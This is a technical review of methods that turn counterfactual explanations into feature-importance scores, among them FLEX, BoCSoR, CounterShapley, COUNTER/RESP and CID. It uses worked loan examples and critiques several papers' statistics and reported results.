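Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, add a threshold so that trivial changes to continuous features do not count. FLEX stands for Feature importance from Layered counterfactual Explanations, and it averages change frequencies over applicants. A categorical feature counts as changed whenever its category differs. A continuous feature counts only if

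$$\frac{|c_{ij}-x_j|}{\mathrm{range}_j}>\tau_j$$

where $\mathrm{range}_j$ is the difference between the feature's highest and lowest values in the training data, and $\tau_j$ is a threshold that the user sets.

Suppose the two counterfactuals that change the first applicant's income raise it by £15,000 and £5,000, and incomes in the data run from £10,000 to £110,000. The rises are 0.15 and 0.05 of the range. With a threshold of 0.1, only the larger rise counts, so income's score falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

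FLEX also reports a magnitude score for each continuous feature, which is the average relative change over all the counterfactuals, including those that don't change the feature. Income's magnitude is $(0.15+0+0.05+0)/4=0.05$. A feature that changed in only one of the four counterfactuals, by a fifth of its range, would have the same magnitude. Dividing the magnitude by the frequency computed without a threshold distinguishes the two cases, because it gives the average size of the changes that do occur, which is 0.1 for income and 0.2 for the other feature.

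The range makes both scores sensitive to extreme values. If the data included one person who earned £1,010,000, the range would grow to a million pounds and the two rises would shrink to 0.015 and 0.005. With the same threshold, income would then score zero. The median absolute deviation, which DiCE uses for its distances, would hardly change. Raising the threshold lowers the scores of continuous features relative to categorical ones, because categorical features have no threshold.

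A more basic difficulty is that a small change can be enough to alter the decision. If someone misses the lender's cut-off by £1,000 of income, a counterfactual that raises only her income by £1,000 gets her the loan, but that change would not be counted under a threshold of 0.1. A threshold suits an analyst who wants to know which features take large changes, but it can hide the features that matter to people near the boundary.

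Keshtmand and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a public dataset of 4,269 loan applications. The classifier, a random forest, was right about 98% of the time on test data. The applicant's credit score changed often, but not always by a large amount. The dataset uses CIBIL scores, an Indian credit rating that runs from 300 to 900. If the applicants cover the whole scale, a threshold of 0.5 ignores any change of 300 points or less.

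### FLEX on accidents and loans

In their main experiment, Keshtmand and colleagues used data on 12,316 traffic accidents in Addis Ababa between 2017 and 2020. They trained a random forest to classify accidents as severe or minor. They then drew 200 severe accidents at random and used DiCE to find ten counterfactuals for each, with the driver's age and sex fixed. Of the 2,000 counterfactuals, 1,460 changed one or two features.

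| Feature | Change frequency | Standard deviation across accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Cause of accident | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Type of junction | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Type of collision | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Vehicle movement | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Weather | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Pedestrian movement | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Light | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Road surface | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The paper ranks driving experience first and cause second, but the data do not support that order. With a standard deviation of 0.24 over 200 accidents, the average has a standard error of $0.24/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.017, which is larger than the 0.01 gap between the two scores. Because both scores come from the same accidents, the error of the gap also depends on the correlation between the two frequencies, which the paper does not report. But even if the gap was 0.02 before rounding, that correlation would have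 to be above 0.8 for the gap to reach two standard errors, which is unlikely for features that can replace each other in a counterfactual. The gap between driving experience and type of junction is only about two standard errors. Road surface, at 0.10, is clearly last.

Keshtmand and colleagues present the standard deviations as a measure of uncertainty, and take their size as evidence that a feature's importance depends on the context. The standard deviation describes how much the scores vary between accidents, and the uncertainty of the average is far smaller. Some of the variation also comes from having only ten counterfactuals per accident. If driving experience had the same underlying frequency of 0.34 in every accident, and the counterfactuals were independent draws, its scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.15. The reported standard deviation of 0.24 suggests that accidents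 do differ, but by less than that figure.

The top feature is clearer in the loan data. Again with 200 factuals and ten counterfactuals each, the credit score changed in 76% of the counterfactuals, a score of 0.76. The loan's term came next at 0.20, then its amount at 0.16. The standard error for the credit score is again about 0.017, so it clearly ranks first. Of the other eight features, three tie at 0.08 and five lie between 0.03 and 0.06, so much of their order is uncertain.

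Keshtmand and colleagues say FLEX takes much less computation than SHAP. They say the computation for FLEX is proportional to the number of features times the number of factuals times the number of counterfactuals for each, while the computation for Kernel SHAP doubles with every added feature. But their formula for FLEX covers only the comparison of old and new values, which for the accident data means 18,000 trivial checks. It leaves out the search for the 2,000 counterfactuals, which takes nearly all the computation because it has to query the model repeatedly. The paper reports no running times to test the claim.

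### Scores for a group of similar inputs

FLEX also has a regional score, which falls between the local and global scores. The user picks a factual and finds the inputs that differ from it on the fewest features. The regional score is the average change frequency over that group. Keshtmand and colleagues built four regions from the accident data: drivers with over ten years of experience, drivers with less than one year, rainy weather and normal weather. Each region consisted of one randomly chosen severe accident that met the condition and the four most similar ones that also met it.

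Experience changed most often for new drivers, and weather changed most often in the rain. Keshtmand and colleagues correlated the regional scores with the global ones across the nine features and found correlations of 0.35 for experienced drivers and 0.50 for new ones. They conclude that global patterns may not hold in every part of the data.

Five accidents are too few to support this conclusion. Suppose someone picked five severe accidents at random from anywhere in the data and treated them as a region. Given the standard deviations in the table, each feature's score would have a standard error of around 0.09, while the standard deviation of the global scores across features is only about 0.07. That much noise would limit the expected correlation with the global scores to roughly 0.6, even with no real difference between the group and the full data. The reported figures are lower, but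 with nine features a correlation can easily fall that far below its expected value.

The paper's account of the experienced drivers is also inconsistent. A table gives the most common value of each feature in the five accidents and the share of counterfactuals that kept it. All five accidents happened in normal weather, and 86% of the counterfactuals kept it. The weather therefore changed in 14% of them, less than its global score of 0.22, yet the paper's discussion of the correlations describes the weather as particularly important in this region. The type of collision changed in 50% of the counterfactuals, the type of junction in 44% and driving experience in 42%.

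Keshtmand and colleagues find that last figure surprising, because it seems to mean that less experience makes an accident less severe, and they suggest overconfidence as a possible reason. A simpler explanation for the direction is that all five drivers in the chosen region were in the highest category of experience, so any change in experience had to be a reduction.

The same table is more informative about vehicle movement because it shows which values changed. The vehicle had turned over in three of the five accidents but in only 14% of the counterfactuals, where going straight was the most common movement. A change frequency alone would not have shown this.

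### BoCSoR: counting only the changes that matter

Change frequency gives every changed feature the same credit, including any that the classifier ignores. Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues (2023), in *From local counterfactuals to global feature importance*, check each feature before they count it. They call their global score the Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio, or BoCSoR, and calculate it in four steps:

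1. Select the inputs of one class that lie near the boundary. These are the ones whose distance to the nearest input of the other class falls below a chosen percentile.
2. For each of them, find several of the nearest inputs of the other class and place evenly spaced points on the lines that lead to them. The closest point that the classifier puts in the other class is the counterfactual.
3. Restore one feature of the counterfactual to its original value and classify the result. If it returns to the original class, the feature is relevant for that input. Repeat this for every feature.
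4. Count the inputs for which each feature is relevant.

The applicant in the opening loan example had 30 points and needed 45, with £30,000 of income, two years in the job and £10,000 of debt. Her nearest approved neighbour might earn £50,000, have four years in the job and owe £5,000, for a total of 65 points. Of nine profiles on the line between them, the first the lender would approve is the middle one, with £40,000 of income, three years in the job and £7,500 of debt, for 47.5 points. Restoring her original income lowers the score to 37.5 and restoring her original time in the job lowers it to 42.5, so both features are relevant. Restoring her original debt lowers it to exactly 45, which is still enough for approval, so debt is not relevant.

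A plain count of changes would have given all three features the same score. BoCSoR also gives a score of zero to any feature the classifier ignores, such as the day of the month in the earlier example, because restoring it cannot affect the classification.

The result depends on the spacing of the points. With 19 points on the line instead of nine, the first approved point scores only 45.75. Restoring her original debt now lowers her score to 43.5, so debt becomes relevant too. As the spacing gets finer, the counterfactual moves closer to the boundary, until every feature that helped counts as relevant, however little it contributed.

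The opposite problem arises when features can substitute for each other. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, and the counterfactual raises both. Restoring either one to its original value still leaves the applicant approved, so neither feature is counted, even though the decision depends only on these two.

The word "solo" in the name can also be misleading. Alfeo and colleagues describe the score as how often changing one feature alone crosses the boundary, but their procedure makes that change starting from the counterfactual. In the example, income is relevant, yet the refused applicant would not get the loan by raising only her income to £40,000, because that would give her 40 points, too few for the loan.

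The published formula also defines the score as a count, although it is called a ratio, so it has to be divided by the number of boundary inputs to be comparable between datasets. Some of those inputs add nothing to the score because the search finds no counterfactual for them. Alfeo and colleagues measured how often the search succeeded on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, where a classifier identified the kind of images or animations people were watching. With two points on each line, the search succeeded for 53% of the boundary inputs in one task and 39% in the other. With ten points it succeeded for 88% and 86%, and with 20 for 94% and 95%.

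The timings for BoCSoR include the search for counterfactuals, unlike those of Keshtmand and colleagues. The brain data have 30,135 features, one for each pair of 246 brain regions. BoCSoR took about three minutes on each task, and Kernel SHAP took about 43 minutes for the same inputs. On two smaller artificial datasets, BoCSoR took just over a second, compared with about 40 seconds for SHAP. BoCSoR is faster partly because it searches only along lines between existing records, which does not guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual. However, it compares every input of one class with every input of the other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of records.

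The artificial datasets had a known order of informativeness, with five informative features followed by increasingly noisy combinations of them. BoCSoR's scores broadly followed that order. When Alfeo and colleagues duplicated the most informative features, BoCSoR gave the copies higher scores than SHAP did, which they take as a sign that correlated features do not distort its scores. That inference holds only if the classifier uses both copies. A classifier can reach the same accuracy with just one, and a high score for the other would then be an error.

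Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi, in *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, later tested BoCSoR on data from a maker of tissue-paper machines. They asked specialists to rate each feature's expected importance for the tissue's bulk and resistance as low, medium or high, and report that BoCSoR agreed with these ratings better than established methods did. The specialists were rating what matters in making paper, though, and a classifier trained on about 650 production records may have learned something else. *Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure*, by Alfeo, extends the score to models that predict a number instead of a class, and reports that it is more reliable than DiCE's importance score and needs much less computation.

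Maratea and Lugubre turn BoCSoR into a regional score. They group the boundary inputs into clusters of similar cases and calculate the share of inputs in each cluster for which a feature is relevant. Because this share is a ratio, it can be compared across clusters of different sizes. They also group the inputs by which features were relevant and check whether the two groupings match, which would mean that similar people get similar explanations.

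They also use a feature's variance, $p(1-p)$, to judge how stable it is within a cluster, where $p$ is the share of inputs for which the feature is relevant. The variance is low when the feature is relevant for nearly all inputs or almost none, but it adds no information beyond $p$. They also calculate the entropy of each cluster's explanations, which measures how varied they are, and treat high entropy as a warning that the cluster has no consistent explanation.

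## Other rules for turning counterfactuals into scores

Change frequency gives every changed feature equal credit, and BoCSoR does the same for every feature it finds relevant. In the BoCSoR example, income and time in the job counted equally, although income added ten points to the applicant's total and time in the job added only five.

### Dividing up the change in the output

Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, give each changed feature a share of the difference between the classifier's score for the counterfactual and its score for the factual. They call these shares Counterfactual Feature Importance values. (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing textual counterfactual explanation intelligibility through Counterfactual Feature Importance*, use the same name for a separate measure for text.)

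There are two ways to calculate the shares. The *greedy* method starts from the factual and makes the change that raises the score most, then the best of the remaining changes, and so on. Each feature gets the rise that occurred at its turn. *CounterShapley* instead averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the changes could be made:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{V\subseteq\delta\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|V|!\,(K-|V|-1)!}{K!}\bigl(M(V\cup\{i\})-M(V)\bigr)$$

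Here $\delta$ is the set of $K$ features that the counterfactual changes, and $M(V)$ is the score when only the features in $V$ have their new values. It is safer to implement the formula than the paper's pseudocode, whose weights are off by one and require the factorial of −1 in the last step.

For a points rule, both methods give each feature the points it added. The counterfactual in the BoCSoR example raised the total by 17.5 points, from 30 to 47.5. Income added 10 of those points, time in the job 5 and debt 2.5. Debt therefore gets 14% of the credit, even though the lender would have approved the application without the change in debt. The shares describe how the score moved, and some of that movement may not have been needed to change the decision. Meulemeester and colleagues avoid this by defining a counterfactual as irreducible, meaning that no smaller set of its changes would alter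 the class. Many generators don't guarantee that.

CounterShapley and the greedy method assign different importance scores when features interact. In one of the paper's examples, a credit-card applicant has a score of 0.2 and needs 0.5. A higher salary and a higher age together bring her to 0.95, and CounterShapley attributes 53.3% of the rise to salary and 46.7% to age. These percentages would result if salary alone brought her to 0.30 and age alone to 0.25. Salary would then add 0.10 if it changed first and 0.70 if it changed second, an average of 0.40. Age would add 0.05 or 0.65, an average of 0.35. The greedy method would change salary first and give it 0.10, which leaves 0.65, or 87% of the rise, for age.

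CounterShapley is fairer to salary here, but its averages don't show how close either change alone comes to securing approval. If salary alone brought the applicant to 0.49 and age alone to 0.44, the shares would still be 53.3% and 46.7%. She would then be 0.01 short of approval with only the new salary, compared with 0.20 in the first case. The paper's *Constellation chart* is useful here because it plots the score for every combination of changes.

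That takes $2^K$ calls to the classifier, as many as CounterShapley. With four changed features this is 16 calls, but with 20 it is over a million, while the greedy method needs about 210. For Kernel SHAP, the exponent is the total number of features, not just the number of changed ones.

When a classifier returns only a class, without a score, CounterShapley gives each of the $K$ features changed in an irreducible counterfactual the same value, $1/K$, because the class changes only after all $K$ features have been changed, and each feature is last equally often. Any information that CounterShapley adds to a count therefore comes from the classifier's score, and is only as meaningful as that score.

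### How the shares compare with SHAP and LIME scores

Meulemeester and colleagues compared CounterShapley with SHAP and LIME on artificial data, using NICE to generate the counterfactuals. For a logistic regression with five features and 1,000 inputs, nearly all the CounterShapley values were positive, because they measure movement towards the other class. SHAP and LIME gave both positive and negative scores. SHAP's scores clustered around zero, while LIME's were generally larger and their distribution had no clear shape.

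CounterShapley also gives many features a score of zero. The next table shows how often each feature had a non-zero score in explanations of a small decision tree that used only the first, second and fifth features.

| Feature | CounterShapley | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fourth | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fifth | 44% | 100% | 100% |

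LIME's scores for the two unused features were small but not zero. The CounterShapley column adds up to 108%, so the average counterfactual changed barely more than one feature. When only one feature changes, it gets the whole rise in the score, so CounterShapley could add little to a plain count for this tree.

For a random forest trained on three informative features and three random ones, counterfactuals changed about 1.7 features on average. The informative features had non-zero scores in 84%, 36% and 31% of explanations, and the random ones in 3% to 7%. Non-zero scores for the random features are not necessarily errors, since a forest can pick up accidental patterns in its training data and use them in its predictions.

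Another test placed the classes in four quadrants of a square, so that both coordinates mattered equally overall. SHAP and LIME gave the horizontal coordinate about the same score everywhere. CounterShapley gave it a high score where the vertical boundary was nearer and a low score elsewhere. Meulemeester and colleagues find both patterns reasonable. An applicant near one boundary probably cares more about that boundary than about the other, but CounterShapley's pattern exists because the generator searched for the nearest boundary. CounterShapley divides credit within a counterfactual, so its scores depend on which counterfactual the generator returns.

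### Averaging over the values a feature could take

One way to avoid that dependence is to do without a generator. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, score a feature by trying all its possible values and weighting each by how common it is. Let $L$ be 1 if the lender refuses an application and 0 if it approves it. For a refused applicant $e^*$, the COUNTER score of feature $F_i$ is

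$$\mathrm{COUNTER}(e^*,F_i)=L(e^*)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(e)\mid e\text{ matches }e^*\text{ on every other feature}\bigr]$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen value of the feature would get her the loan if everything else stayed the same.

The applicant from the opening example would reach the required 45 points with an income of £45,000 or with five years in the job. If 30% of applicants earn that much and 40% have been in their jobs that long, income scores 0.3 and time in the job scores 0.4. Debt scores zero, because she would have only 40 points even with no debt.

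Unlike a count, the COUNTER score gives little weight to rare values that happen to change the decision. Bertossi and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a customer called Alice but once approved someone identical to her except for being born in Luxembourg. A generator could return that change as a counterfactual, which would raise the count for place of birth. The COUNTER score for place of birth is close to zero, since the bank refused nearly everyone else who differed from Alice only in birthplace.

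A COUNTER score of zero can be misleading, though. Paying off her debt would get the applicant the loan if she also earned a little more. The RESP score, named after a measure of responsibility from earlier work on causation, deals with this by first changing some other features, which it calls a *contingency*. The contingency must leave the applicant refused. RESP then calculates the COUNTER score from this new starting point and divides it by one plus the number of features in the contingency:

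$$\mathrm{RESP}(e^*,F_i,\Gamma,w)=\frac{L(e')-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(e'')\mid e''\text{ matches }e'\text{ except on }F_i\bigr]}{1+|\Gamma|}$$

Here $e'$ is the application after the features in $\Gamma$ take the values $w$. RESP uses the smallest contingency that gives a nonzero score, with the values $w$ that give the highest score.

Taking the highest score can oddly rank the applicant's debt above her income, even though a higher income alone could get her the loan and paying off her debt alone could not. Suppose the lender records income in whole thousands and 70% of applicants owe £9,000 or less. Raising her income to £44,000 gives her 44 points, which is still a refusal, but any debt of £9,000 or less would then get her the loan. Debt therefore scores $0.7/2=0.35$. Income already scores 0.3 without a contingency, so RESP keeps that score.

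The discount does not prevent this, because the search may move the applicant to one step from the boundary before it tests debt, while testing income from her actual feature values. An analyst using RESP should therefore rank features separately for each contingency size.

### The choice of population

COUNTER and RESP need no generator, but they need a distribution of feature values. If 60% of applicants earned at least £45,000 instead of 30%, income's score would double, even though the applicant and the lending rule stayed the same. The distances in the first example similarly depended on the population.

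Bertossi and colleagues consider two distributions. The *product* distribution draws each feature independently, at the frequencies observed in the data. It covers every combination of values but ignores correlations, so a contingency could combine an age of 20 with 25 years in the same job. The *empirical* distribution contains only the records in the data. This keeps the correlations but makes RESP useless, because RESP can credit a feature without a contingency only if some record matches the applicant on every other feature and differs on that one.

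With many features, such a record hardly ever exists. Bertossi and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how often RESP would find an explanation for a randomly chosen input. With 30 features, ten values each and 10,000 records, their formula gives about 1 in 5,000, even when eight other features may change as well. (The paper prints a figure ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

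The choice of distribution matters for SHAP too. Bertossi and colleagues show that computing SHAP under the product distribution is intractable in general, so they used the empirical distribution for SHAP and the product distribution for RESP. Any difference between the two scores in their experiments may therefore come from the distributions and not from the scores themselves.

If COUNTER and SHAP use the same distribution, a feature's COUNTER score divided by the number of features equals the part of its SHAP value that comes from adding that feature last, when all the others already have the applicant's values. With three features, income's COUNTER score of 0.3 therefore contributes 0.1 to its SHAP value.

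### COUNTER and RESP on credit data

For their main experiment, Bertossi and colleagues used data from a public challenge by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. They trained a two-layer model on 23 features and sought explanations for the 1,020 test applicants it classified as bad risks. When they allowed at most one feature in the contingency, RESP found no explanation for 101 of these applicants (about 10%). A lender that must give every refused applicant a reason would need another method for these people, or larger contingencies, which take more computation.

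They compared the rest with an explanation based on the model's own weights. Both methods most often ranked the time since the last credit inquiry first. They differed on the external risk estimate, which was RESP's second most common top feature but never ranked first in the weight-based explanation.

For one applicant, the weights ranked two late-payment features at the top, ahead of the external risk estimate, which was 61. But raising the estimate to 81 would have changed the classification, and no change to either late-payment feature would have. The methods differ because the weights-based method uses only how much the applicant's current values add to her risk, while RESP also uses how much other values would have added, which is the relevant comparison for someone who wants a different decision. The agreement elsewhere is some evidence that RESP finds features the model relies on,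 although Bertossi and colleagues had to reconstruct the model and its explanation from an incomplete published description.

### Comparing attempts that succeed with attempts that fail

A generator may change a feature often only because it changes every feature often, as DiCE's random generator did with two features that were not inputs to the forest. Comparing the candidates that changed the class with those that did not can help detect such changes. If a feature takes the same values in both groups, it probably had little to do with the outcome.

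Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, turn this comparison into a score. CID stands for Counterfactual Importance Distribution. For each factual it generates 50 candidates that change the class and 50 that do not, which the paper calls positive and negative counterfactuals. It then estimates the distribution of each feature in both sets with *kernel density estimation*, which replaces every value with a small curve, usually bell-shaped, and averages the curves. If $p$ and $q$ are the two estimated densities, the feature's score is

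$$d_1(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The fraction is the overlap, which is the area that lies under both curves divided by the area that lies under at least one of them. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no values.

In the paper's worked example, the density $p$ has a constant height of $1/2$ between 0 and 2. The density $q$ has a height of $19/40$ over the same interval and $1/60$ between 2 and 5. The area under the lower curve at each point is $2\times19/40=0.95$, and the area under the higher curve is $2\times1/2+3\times1/60=1.05$. The score is therefore $1-0.95/1.05=2/21$, or about 0.095. It is low because only 5% of $q$'s area lies where $p$ is zero, even though that region is longer than the one they share.

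Conti and colleagues prove that $d_1$ is a metric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The proof guarantees that CID measures the difference between two distributions consistently, but it doesn't show whether that difference is a good measure of importance.

CID can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier approves an input when two numerical features are both high or both low, and refuses it otherwise. If the generator tries all four combinations equally often, each feature is high in half the successes and half the failures. CID then gives both features a score near zero, although together they determine the outcome. A change frequency would at least show that the successful candidates changed one or the other.

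CID can also make the opposite error because its samples are small. By a rough calculation with CID's standard settings, two sets of 50 values drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution would score about 0.2 on average, so the day of the month in the lender example could get a score of that size by chance. CID also applies only to numerical features, because the estimated curves become unstable when a feature has just a few possible values.

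### CID on the Diabetes and Heart data

Conti and colleagues tested CID on two medical datasets, using a logistic regression for the Diabetes data and a random forest for the Heart data. They used DiCE's random generator. When they repeated the calculation 100 times for the first test record in each dataset, CID's scores varied more than DiCE's. They averaged the scores over ten repetitions in the main tests.

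They first compared CID's top four features with those of other methods. On the Diabetes data, the average overlap was 46% with DiCE's importance score, 57% with SHAP and 53% with LIME. On the Heart data, it was 35%, 33% and 35%. The other three methods overlapped more with each other, at 67% to 84% on Diabetes and 53% to 71% on Heart.

CID's agreement with the other methods is close to what a random ranking would achieve. On average, two random rankings would share half of their top four features on the Diabetes data, which have eight features, and 31% on the usual version of the Heart data, which has 13. Conti and colleagues conclude that CID offers a complementary view of the model, but the test cannot distinguish such a view from noise.

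Conti and colleagues tested changes to CID's own settings on 100 inputs. When they replaced the bell-shaped curve with two other standard shapes, the new top four features on the Diabetes data overlapped with the original four by only 24% and 27%. Replacing the random generator with the genetic one left an overlap of 16%. Random rankings would be expected to overlap by 50%, so the new settings came close to reversing the order, unless the appendix calculates agreement differently from the main text.

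Conti and colleagues used two measures of *faithfulness* to find out which method describes the model best. For *comprehensiveness*, they masked the features one by one, starting with the most important, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. If masking three features in turn lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the falls are 0 (before any masking), 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and their average is 0.3. Higher is better, because masking important features should lower the probability a lot. For *sufficiency*, they started with everything masked, restored the features in order of importance and averaged the remaining gap from the original probability, which should be small.

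| Method | Comprehensiveness, Diabetes | Comprehensiveness, Heart | Sufficiency, Diabetes | Sufficiency, Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CID | 0.54 | 1.80 | −0.13 | 2.21 |
| DiCE | 0.05 | 1.24 | 0.39 | 2.72 |
| SHAP | 0.13 | 1.37 | 0.37 | 2.70 |
| LIME | 0.13 | 1.82 | 0.37 | 2.27 |

The Heart values cannot be right as described. Each is supposed to be an average of differences between two probabilities, and such an average cannot exceed 1.

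The Diabetes values are possible, but their margins of error are inconsistent with each other. The paper defines a margin as two standard errors. CID's 0.54 has a margin of 0.26, and an average of probability differences can have a margin that wide only if the test set has fewer than about 45 people. The overlap between SHAP and LIME on the same test set has a margin of only 0.02. Each person's overlap must be a multiple of a quarter, so a margin that narrow requires at least about 90 people.

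Conti and colleagues may have reported sums instead of averages, which would explain both problems. Dividing by the number of steps would not change the order of the methods within a dataset, so CID would still lead on the Diabetes data and tie with LIME for first place in comprehensiveness on the Heart data. But this is a guess, and it raises another problem. On the Diabetes data, the margins for CID's alternative settings are about a ninth as wide as for the standard one, and eight features give nine steps. If they divided only the alternative results by nine, the standard setting's comprehensiveness on the same scale would be 0.06, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for the others. That would make it the worst of the four settings, although it is by far the best in the published results. The Heart results do not follow this pattern.

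Even if the published figures are correct, CID's lead in comprehensiveness depends on its settings. On the Diabetes data, the alternatives scored 0.12 to 0.16 for comprehensiveness, about the same as SHAP and LIME, although their sufficiency was still better, between 0 and 0.05.

Masking causes a separate problem because Conti and colleagues replaced each masked value with the feature's average, which they acknowledge may bias the results. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000, and the lender refuses an applicant who earns exactly that but would be approved if she earned £5,000 more. Masking her income changes nothing, so a method that ranks income first gets no credit for it. The test favours methods that pick features on which a person is unusual, which may not be the features that would change the decision.

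Conti and colleagues presented CID at the Northern Lights Deep Learning Conference in January 2026. The claim that CID describes the model more faithfully than SHAP or LIME depends on the faithfulness tests, and it needs a new test with the calculation corrected or explained. The definition of the score and the proof that it is a metric do not depend on these tests.

### Choosing a rule

CounterShapley is the right method for someone who has one counterfactual and wants to know what each of its changes contributed. If the counterfactual changes only a few features, it is also useful to look at the classifier's score for every combination of changes, since the calculation produces these scores anyway. The greedy method suits people who plan to make the changes one after another, as long as they know that the shares depend on the order.

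COUNTER directly measures whether a different value of a single feature would have changed the decision. An explanation based on it should state which population supplied the values. RESP is useful when no single change could have reversed the decision. In that case the explanation should name the contingency, meaning the other changes it assumes, because "lower debt would help" is poor advice if it assumes a salary of £44,000.

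An auditor who wants to know how often a lender's advice involves income needs only the change frequency, with FLEX's threshold if small changes are unimportant. If the auditor suspects that the generator changes features regardless of their effect, CID's comparison with failed attempts is a sensible check for numerical features. To see how large a score chance alone can produce, the auditor can pool the successes and failures, split them at random into two sets of 50 and recalculate the scores. Only features that score clearly higher with the real sets than with the random ones deserve attention.

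## What the scores say about necessity and sufficiency

People usually read a high change frequency as a sign that the decision depended on the feature. Mothilal and Tan gave this reading a theoretical basis in 2021. They argued that if a feature changes often in counterfactuals, its original value was largely *necessary* for the original classification. Checking this requires a definition of necessity that does not mention a generator, and they took theirs from Joseph Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*.

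### Actual causes and but-for causes

Suppose a lender gives four points for a steady job, one for savings and one for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least five points. An applicant with all three has six points and gets the loan. Without the job she would have had two points and been refused, so the job is a *but-for cause* of the approval. Her savings are not, because she would still have had five points without them.

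It would be odd to conclude that the savings played no part. If she had had no guarantor, they would have decided the matter. Halpern's broader notion of an *actual cause* covers such cases. In the version that Mothilal and Tan use, a feature value is an actual cause of a classification under three conditions:

1. The input has that value, and the classifier gives it that classification.
2. There is some setting of other features under which the original value still leads to the original classification and a different value does not.
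3. If the cause consists of several feature values, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

The setting in the second condition is a contingency, like the ones in the RESP score. An actual cause that needs no contingency is a but-for cause. In the example, all three of the applicant's advantages are actual causes of the approval, but only the job is a but-for cause.

In his book, Halpern prefers a stricter version, in which a contingency can hold other features only at their actual values. The savings alone are then not a cause, but the savings and guarantor together are, because she would have had four points without them. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) follows Halpern's convention that part of a cause is also a cause, so the savings count as a cause again. The details of the definitions can matter more elsewhere.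 Chockler and Halpern (2024) write in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that the 2021 paper's changes to Halpern's definition of an explanation seem minor but make one of their theorems fail.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Few feature values are necessary or sufficient without exception. Mothilal and Tan therefore use two probabilities, which also come from Halpern:

$$\alpha=\Pr(x_j=a\text{ is a cause of }y^*\mid x_j=a,\ y=y^*)\qquad\quad \beta=\Pr(y=y^*\mid x_j\leftarrow a)$$

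Here $a$ is the feature's original value and $y^*$ is the original classification. The arrow means setting the feature to $a$ while the other features vary. The first probability, $\alpha$, measures necessity and the second, $\beta$, measures sufficiency.

For counterfactuals, Mothilal and Tan count only but-for causes. Necessity is then the share of new values of one feature that change the classification while everything else stays the same. For a single refused applicant, this share is the COUNTER score of Bertossi and colleagues if both use the same distribution of new values.

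The two probabilities can rank features in opposite orders. For example, a lender might require a bank account and either a high income or large savings. Of all applicants, 90% have an account, 10% have a high income and 10% have large savings, independently. For an applicant with all three, the account is necessary but the income is not, because she has savings. If we keep her high income and redraw her other two features from the applicant population, she is still approved in 90% of cases, because 90% of applicants have an account. If we keep only her account, she is approved in just 19% of cases, the share of applicants with a high income or large savings.

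Mothilal and Tan consider $\alpha$ too computationally demanding to use in practice, so they use change frequency as a score inspired by it. They do not prove that a higher change frequency means greater necessity. Keshtmand and colleagues built FLEX on the same idea in 2025 and call that idea a hypothesis.

The idea fails for some simple rules, whatever the generator. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. Every valid counterfactual must lower both, so each feature has a change frequency of 1. Yet neither is a but-for cause, because lowering one alone would not change the decision, so $\alpha$ in the form meant for counterfactuals is 0 for both. Each is an actual cause in the broader sense, so the change frequency does reflect a causal role here, but it does not measure the quantity that inspired it.

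### A model with two features

In an example from the appendix to the 2021 paper, the model returns $y=1$ when $0.45x_1+0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5. Both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the factual is $x_1=x_2=1$, which gives a total of 0.55. The appendix gives the scores from several explanation methods but not $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which can be worked out by hand from the rule.

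With $x_2$ kept at 1, the output changes when $0.45x_1$ falls below 0.4. This happens for every $x_1$ below 0.889, so the necessity of $x_1$ is 0.889. With $x_1$ kept at 1, the output changes when $0.1x_2$ falls below 0.05, so the necessity of $x_2$ is 0.5.

To measure the sufficiency of $x_1$, we hold it at 1 and let $x_2$ vary. The output stays at 1 for the upper half of $x_2$'s range, so the sufficiency of $x_1$ is 0.5. If we instead hold $x_2$ at 1, the output stays at 1 only when $x_1$ is at least 0.889, so the sufficiency of $x_2$ is 0.111. Each sufficiency is one minus the necessity of the other feature, because in a model with two features, varying everything except one feature means varying only the other.

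The Shapley values need one more number, the probability of an output of 1 when both features vary. The inputs that qualify form a triangle with sides of 0.111 and 0.5, so the probability is 0.028. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can take their original values gives

$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.028)+(1-0.111)\bigr]=0.68$$

$$\varphi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.111-0.028)+(1-0.5)\bigr]=0.29$$

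The next table sets these values beside the scores that Mothilal and Tan report.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, calculated | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency, calculated | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| Shapley value, calculated | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| SHAP, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, median as background | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Change frequency, DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
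| Change frequency, 2017 search | 1.0 | 0.975 |

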